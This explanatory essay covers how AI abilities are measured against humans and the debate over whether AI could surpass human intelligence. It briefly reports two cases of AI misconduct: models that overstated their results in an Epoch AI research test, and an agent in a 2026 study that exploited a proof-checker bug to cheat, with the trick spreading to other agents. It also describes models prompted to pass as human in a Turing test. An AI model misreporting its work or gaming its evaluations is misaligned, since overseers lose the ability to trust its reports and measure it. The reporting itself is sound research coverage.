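Some of the models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, that of a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops, writes very short messages and knows little about the world. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

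| Machine | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

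The result is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing might have expected. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with or without the persona, but the persona doubled its success. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in every game the model had to seem more human than a real person. But a better style could be enough if interrogators judge mainly by style, and many did. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human.

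Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems. The result is still good evidence that a model can hold a short conversation as well as a person, which is all that Chen's team requires for the lowest tier. The interrogators were not experts, and a longer test might have been harder to pass.

### Difficult problems with definite answers

FrontierMath tests mathematical ability much more directly. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later that year. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported that it had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

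There is little sign that the models did well because they had seen the answers, although OpenAI paid for the test and makes both models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch kept the other 20 private. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, and five of them were among the hidden 20, compared with about three expected if access made no difference. A score of 97.6% also leaves almost no room for failures on hidden problems, provided that Epoch still holds back a similar share.

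GPT-6 Astra can solve these problems, and very few mathematicians could solve so many in so many areas. But the test covers only one part of a mathematician's work, because someone else has already chosen a question that can be answered, and the model does not have to explain why the answer is interesting.

ARC-AGI-3 is another test where the score can depend heavily on the set-up. It consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the games (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). With OpenAI's own software, it scored 99.9%.

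The 37-point difference has two possible explanations, and the two scores alone cannot show which is right. The standard software may have held the model back in ways that have little to do with reasoning, as a short-sighted person does badly in an exam without glasses. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* calls ignoring such obstacles "auxiliary oversight". Alternatively, the engineers may have done part of the thinking when they wrote the new software.

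### Tests from animal psychology

In 2019 Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret, Marta Halina and colleagues introduced the Animal-AI Environment, a virtual arena with tests that psychologists use on animals. In one kind of test, food is visible behind a transparent barrier, and the player has to move away from the food to get around the barrier. In another, the food rolls out of sight, and the player has to remember that it still exists. Competitors trained their systems without seeing the tests in advance.

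In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the AI systems. The children and the AI systems were about equally good at finding their way to visible food. The children were much better at detours and hidden food, and both groups did badly at using tools. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues put language models in the arena. The models could do some of the tests without special training, but children did better. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to newer ones.

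This design is useful because it tests abilities that most people never think to test, since every healthy child has them. A bar exam does not test whether candidates know that a ball still exists when it is behind a wall. Examiners can assume that a person knows this, but not that a machine does.

Epoch AI also tests learning from experience, which exams usually do not measure. Each model plays the board game *Earthborne Rangers* eight times for practice and twice for a score, and the better score counts. When Epoch launched the test, it found that models did not improve with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median human player on average and have occasionally matched top players. A high score alone does not show that a model learned from practice, since it might have played just as well in its first game. Testing for learning requires comparing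 its early games with its later ones.

### Discoveries in mathematics

A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has nearly $2n$. A grid with more carefully chosen spacing has even more, but Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than $n$. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have more pairs than he thought possible. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

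In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a more famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys the equations could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work.

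Critics of AI mathematics had a good case at the start of 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that models had solved some of Erdős's problems mostly by searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of these problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports found that mathematicians had already solved several of the problems, one of them in an offhand remark in a 1981 article, and that the AI researchers had not noticed.

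A lack of attention cannot explain the results of May and September, because many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed to solve both problems for decades. Whether the new proofs count as the "revolutionary" breakthroughs of Chen's highest tier is a matter of judgement, but they certainly exceed what the expert tier requires.

A discovery shows that a system can do something at least once, but not how often it fails, since companies seldom announce the problems their models could not solve. It can also be unclear how much people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method for the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. The proof is correct either way, but if Buckmaster is right, the agents solved less of the problem on their own.

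AI systems have similar achievements outside mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention one that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, and another that translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks.

### Samples of real work

AI systems perform much worse on ordinary professional tasks. In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety tested them on real freelance projects, such as designing products and analysing data. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best system produced work a reasonable client would accept in only 2.5% of cases.

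AI models improved but still rarely met every requirement of longer projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June 2026 test that simulates office projects lasting several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met every requirement in 3% of the tasks. In 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of them.

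In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% on average, as did GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

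These tests come closest to measuring what employers want to know, but they have limits. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, whose staff decide what counts as good. The employee standard is also much higher than the level of a typical person, who could not do most of Epoch's research, so a model that fails to meet it could still count as human-level AI. A stronger reason to doubt that the models have reached human level is that they can fail to notice when a first attempt is not good enough, which a typical person often notices.

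The ranking of models can reverse from one test of work to another. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. In Epoch's tests, Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2.

### Inventing a way to train AI

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

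Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their results can't show that they could have invented it. Any test that uses a human discovery as the hidden answer has this problem once the discovery appears in the training data.

The AI company Prime Intellect reports a similar result from its own experiments, in which agents had no internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ideas resembled ones already in the literature.

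Differences in the models, the scale of effort and the tasks may explain why AI could settle the Navier–Stokes problem in September but did badly at training experiments in October. An experiment that costs thousands of dollars is a much smaller effort than 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. Each step in a proof either follows or does not, but a training experiment gives a noisy result, and a model has to judge whether a small improvement is real.

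### Physical tasks

AI systems have quickly become better at controlling robots, but from a low starting point. In the RoboDojo test, a model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also outperformed most systems built specifically for robots.

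In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of a video in which the model controls real robots as they solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. Anthropic says the model's skill extends to robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained on, so some of what it learned elsewhere seems to carry over to moving objects.

None of these results includes a comparison with people. An adult can usually unscrew a bottle cap on the first try, in any kitchen, while talking. A video of one success does not show how often the robot fails or how long it takes. These results are therefore only weak evidence of how close a general model is to human physical skill, though they are good evidence that it can learn to act in the physical world.

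### Why the same system can be both better and worse than people

The business professor Ethan Mollick calls this uneven pattern of ability "jagged". In his One Useful Thing article *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. There were no public instructions, but the model read the code of the programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first try. Mollick still concludes that the model is only "almost" AGI, even if AGI means matching most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. The model remains well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

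Part of the explanation is that some answers are much easier to check than others. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a single attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, the chance that 10,000 independent attempts all fail is about 1 in 22,000. A proof-checking program can then pick out a correct one. Real attempts are less independent, since copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, but making many attempts is still an enormous advantage. A model that writes research plans has no such program to choose the best of 10,000, and Epoch found that models are poor at judging their own work.

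Ordinary work also tends to have many requirements at once. If a task has $m$ independent requirements and the model meets each with probability $q$, it meets them all with probability $q^m$. For ten requirements, this gives

$$0.65^{10} \approx 0.013 \qquad\qquad 0.82^{10} \approx 0.14$$

A model that meets 65% of the requirements on average might get only about one task in 75 completely right, and one that meets 82% might get one in seven. A model can therefore have a respectable average without producing work that anyone could use unchanged. A moderate improvement in that average could also greatly increase the number of tasks it gets completely right.

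Training widens the gap in AI performance between fields. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so developers need an automatic way to check for it. This is easy for proofs and for programs that must pass tests, but hard for advice, design and judgement. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks also favour easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. High scores are therefore concentrated in the areas where models have had the most training.

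The text that models learn from also leaves out some of what people know at work. Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs Leiter Reports, says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because they learn from written judgments, which omit many of the real reasons for a decision. Employees likewise learn what a manager cares about from years of unrecorded conversations. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted.

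People's abilities are uneven too, but in more familiar ways. Someone who can do research in mathematics can almost certainly also read a chart, remember yesterday's meeting and notice that a report is unfinished. Examiners rely on these connections when they test a few abilities and assume the rest. The connections need not hold in a machine that learned in a completely different way, so its score in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it would run a project.

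This also makes "human level" a poor description of any single moment in AI development. GPT-6 Astra was far better at mathematics than most people before it could do a research assistant's job. If this pattern continues, the first system that can do almost everything a typical person can will already be superhuman in many fields.

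## Whether AI can exceed human intelligence

AI systems already exceed the best people in single fields, such as chess and some kinds of mathematics. It is less clear whether one system could exceed them in nearly every field, or whether something would stop machines at about the human level.

### Whether the human level is a ceiling

It is unlikely that humans, the most intelligent animals on Earth, are also as intelligent as anything could be. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a computer in a data centre. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he describes all the human minds so far as "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. That is probably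 true, but it doesn't show that any of the other possible minds are more intelligent.

The history of civilisation is better evidence. People began to farm and build cities soon, by evolutionary standards, after they became able to, so human intelligence is probably not far above the minimum that civilisation requires. Even the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who doubts that far greater intelligence is possible, agrees that it would be surprising if this minimum were also the maximum possible.

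The way engineers build AI could also limit its intelligence. Language models learn from what people have written, so they might never get beyond human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with none of the science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model could arrive at general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

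No person has done that either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took many people more than two centuries of mathematics and experiments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the fairer test of whether an AI system could discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said none could.

The abstraction barrier comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, who argues that only a being with experiences can form new basic concepts. That claim conflates intelligence with consciousness, and someone could reject it and still worry that human text is too narrow a source. But human examples do not always limit what AI can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go only by playing against itself, and became better than any person. Self-play works well in these games because the rules determine who has won. Scientific ideas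 have to be tested by experiments, which take much longer than a game.

### Speed, number and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes three ways a system might exceed human intelligence. It might think faster than a person, consist of many minds working together, or have thoughts of a quality that people can't match. The guide compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones.

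Speed and number multiply each other. Suppose a company has a system that thinks as well as a skilled person but 50 times as fast, and runs 1,000 copies of it for a week:

$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times 1\ \text{week} = 50{,}000\ \text{weeks} \approx 960\ \text{years}$$

These years include no time off for sleep or weekends, so if a person works 2,000 hours a year, the copies do about 4,200 working years of thinking in the week.

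A thousand copies of an AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, might not produce centuries of progress in a week. If each step of a problem depends on the one before, the copies cannot divide the work, and they accomplish only what one person could in 50 weeks. Groups also spend time communicating. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, but one person working ten times as fast might find it in a tenth of the time. Groups benefit because their members know different things and try different approaches, but 1,000 identical copies would lack much of that variety.

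Chalmers does not count speed alone as greater intelligence, though he accepts that the two are hard to distinguish. In his reply to critics, he imagines a being that could do in one second what took hundreds of geniuses five years in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He says it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, if not mice.

A being that did in one second what takes people five years may be physically impossible. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so even if the being consisted of hundreds of minds working side by side, each would have to think about 160 million times as fast as a person. Bostrom estimates that electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, and a program might need many steps to do what a brain does in one.

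Quality is the hardest kind of improvement to measure. A million crows would not work out algebra however fast they thought, so quality must matter. But nobody knows what it would mean for a thought to be ten times as good. The philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity offers a rough guide, distinguishing between combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring an existing set of ideas (as a composer does in an established style), and creating a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory.

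In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that surprised expert commentators and turned out to be highly effective. Genewein and colleagues say that this move and the theorems AI has proved arguably belong mostly to the first two kinds of creativity. A new way of thinking would be stronger evidence that a machine's thoughts were better than ours. But very few people ever create one, so a machine could be a better thinker than almost everyone without creating one.

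### What a digital system can do that a brain cannot

A digital system only as capable as a person would still have several advantages. Genewein and colleagues list some that grow as computers improve. Current models can read several books in seconds. Extra computing power lets a system think faster or consider more possibilities at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. An operator can pause it, save it, restore it later or move it to a better computer.

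The operator can also copy the system along with everything it has learned, and this may be the greatest advantage. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training the next one takes just as long. Once one copy of a digital system has learned a skill, every new copy can start with it. Identical copies can also learn together. Each computes how its experience should change the connections in its network, and then all the copies apply the average of these changes.

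Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge some disadvantages of digital systems. Analog devices, which compute with continuous quantities, could in principle use less energy. A digital system must also convert continuous signals from the physical world into symbols and its decisions back into movements. Shared experience can mislead, because a record of someone's actions may leave out what that person knew when they chose them.

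The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from being slow communicators. Speech conveys information so slowly that people have to compress what they know into general ideas and guess what their listeners already understand. A machine that can transmit huge amounts of data has less need to do this, so it might never learn to. Language models seem to have picked up many of these general ideas from human text, but it is unclear whether this is enough for them to invent new ones.

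### Four routes past the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might get from roughly the median human level to far beyond it. Developers could pursue all of them at once.

The most predictable route is to keep scaling up computing power, data and models. The paper estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these give

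$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

which the paper rounds down to a tenfold increase each year in "effective compute", the amount of useful computation available. After ten years at that rate, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run today.

Spending could hardly grow that fast for a decade, because it would have to rise about 9,500-fold. But even if spending didn't grow, the paper estimates that the cost of running a given system would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a computation that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The lower cost would not by itself create new abilities.

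Another route to exceeding human intelligence is a new kind of AI. Current models are poor at learning continuously after training and at planning over long periods. Developers may fix these weaknesses gradually or may need a quite different design, and nobody can predict when someone will find one.

Large groups of AI agents might exceed human intelligence even if no single agent did, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others at a time, whereas an AI chief executive could, in effect, talk to every employee at once. It is an open question how much a group gains if its members are all copies of one model.

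The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems by writing better code, designing better chips, or producing training data for the next system. A group of agents can also specialise, and use the resources this saves to support more specialists. AI already speeds up AI research somewhat, but nobody knows whether the process would accelerate or soon run out of improvements.

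The paper also lists seven frictions that might slow or stop progress, with possible remedies or opposing pressures:

| Friction | Why it might slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good text to train on may run out | Simulations, practice and data that models generate |
| Resources | Costs, energy use and demand for chips may grow too fast | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
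| Method | Current neural networks may not be enough | New designs |
| Research | Discoveries may become harder to make | AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Models may be unable to form new concepts | Learning from direct experience, or large groups |
| Evaluation | It is hard to test general ability above the human level | AI help in writing and marking tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition may lead to restrictions | Commercial and military competition |

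Evaluation is a particular problem for recursive improvement, because a system that changes itself needs a way to test whether each change has helped. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating. A system that can exploit its evaluation in this way may score higher without becoming more capable.

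### Machines that design better machines

The best-known argument that AI could far exceed human intelligence is based on recursive improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion".

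Chalmers turns this into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be AI far more intelligent than any human.
4. So there will be AI far more intelligent than any human before too long.

"Soon" means within decades here. As in Chalmers's emulation argument, each premise holds only if no disaster or other obstacle gets in the way.

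The second premise, which Chalmers calls the extension premise, depends on whether people can easily improve the method that produces human-level AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as he points out, people cannot make their children more intelligent by getting better at sex. Likewise, a more accurate emulation of a brain would match the original more closely but would not exceed its intelligence. Developers can usually improve a learning algorithm, however, or train it for longer. Current AI systems come from machine learning, and their developers have improved them repeatedly, so the extension premise seems plausible if a similar method reaches the human level.

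The third premise, the amplification premise, relies on Good's reasoning and needs a much stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that each generation of machines designs another that is 10% more intelligent. The 49th generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that started the process. Now suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on:

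$$1.1^{49} \approx 107 \qquad\qquad 1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

In that case, no generation would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original machine.

The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is not obvious, and Chalmers accepts that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. He therefore offers a version that does not mention intelligence and requires only some ability, such as programming, that lets a system create successors with proportionately more of the same ability. Other abilities would then improve only if they were connected to the first.

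This version suits current AI better because its abilities are so uneven. Superhuman mathematical ability would not start an intelligence explosion unless it also made a system much better at designing AI. Models did far worse than people in Epoch AI's test of whether they could invent a training method.

### Whether the gains would shrink

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that Chalmers's argument proves too much. If intelligence explosions are likely, he argues, one has probably happened already. The resulting superintelligent beings would run many simulations of worlds like ours, so we probably live in a simulation. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them.

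Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings might run millions of simulations and look only at the statistics afterwards, so they would have little to fear from any one simulation. He also points out that Prinz's prediction is compatible with his own conclusion, which already makes an exception for disasters. Prinz's objection is about whether we would survive long enough to build such machines, and does not show that they are impossible.

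McDermott objects that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, as in the second calculation above. Chalmers answers that he defines each step as having at least a fixed size, which rules out such a series. His reply is logically correct, but the two can still disagree about whether steps of that size would continue.

Chalmers gives some reasons to think they would. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but it was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He adds that designers do not have to improve a system in small steps, because they can see a promising but very different design and move straight to it. He admits he has no conclusive argument.

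Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this case is far too weak. The Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also equates intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still unable to design a computer. And Turing's computers could not design anything themselves.

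Thorstad argues that research gets harder over time because people make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

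Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder, but note that digital researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, then in little more than a year a company could run 18 times as many for the same money. That is a good reply for the part of research that consists of thinking, but the extra researchers would still need to run experiments.

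Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in performance, for instance in chess ratings and weather forecasting. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because every extra 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. This reply does not work for weather forecasting, where improvement is measured directly in extra days of accurate forecasts.

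Fast growth often ends sooner than people expect. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if its growth kept accelerating. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed.

Thorstad makes a strong case against assuming an intelligence explosion, but does not say that one is physically impossible. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. Machines could surpass us without an explosion, because the extension premise requires only a modest improvement on a human-level system. Shrinking gains would affect how far and how quickly they surpassed us.

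### Limits on any intelligence

The laws of physics limit any system, however intelligent. No signal can travel faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to go halfway round the Earth. In that time, a system that thought a million times as fast as a person would do more than 18 hours of human thinking. A very fast system spread around the world would therefore have to work as a group of fairly independent parts. Every computer also needs energy, though the theoretical minimum is far below what real machines use.

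Mathematics imposes another kind of limit. For some problems, every known exact method takes about twice as long each time the problem grows by one item. A computer that was 1,000 times as fast could handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Genewein and colleagues give the example of perfect chess, which would require searching through more possible games than even a very advanced computer could manage. Yet chess programs easily beat every human player by using good approximations. Machines may therefore do well in practice even on problems that they provably cannot solve perfectly.

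The growth of small errors also limits how far ahead anyone can predict chaotic systems such as the weather. If forecast errors double every two days, a superintelligent system that measured the atmosphere 1,000 times as accurately as we do would extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days.

Some knowledge also requires waiting. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless someone understands the body well enough to simulate the result. Suppose that a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. Thinking 50 times as fast shortens it to

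$$\frac{9}{50} + 1 = 1.18\ \text{years}$$

This makes the project about 8.5 times as fast, not 50 times, and no increase in thinking speed could ever make it more than ten times as fast. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms, whose overall speed is limited by the parts that nobody can speed up. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiments, but a more intelligent system might choose them better and need fewer of them, which could save time.

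A machine could be more intelligent than any human and still be unable to do many things. No human or machine can average more than half the reward in Legg and Hutter's coin game, because the coins are random. No machine could reliably beat a child who has learned noughts and crosses, because the child can force a draw. A machine might also know how to build a fusion power station but lack the materials, money or permission.

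A good approximation might be enough to cure ageing, as it is to win at chess, or a cure might depend on experiments that take decades. Greater intelligence would help in both cases, but in the second the cure might come too late for anyone who is already old.
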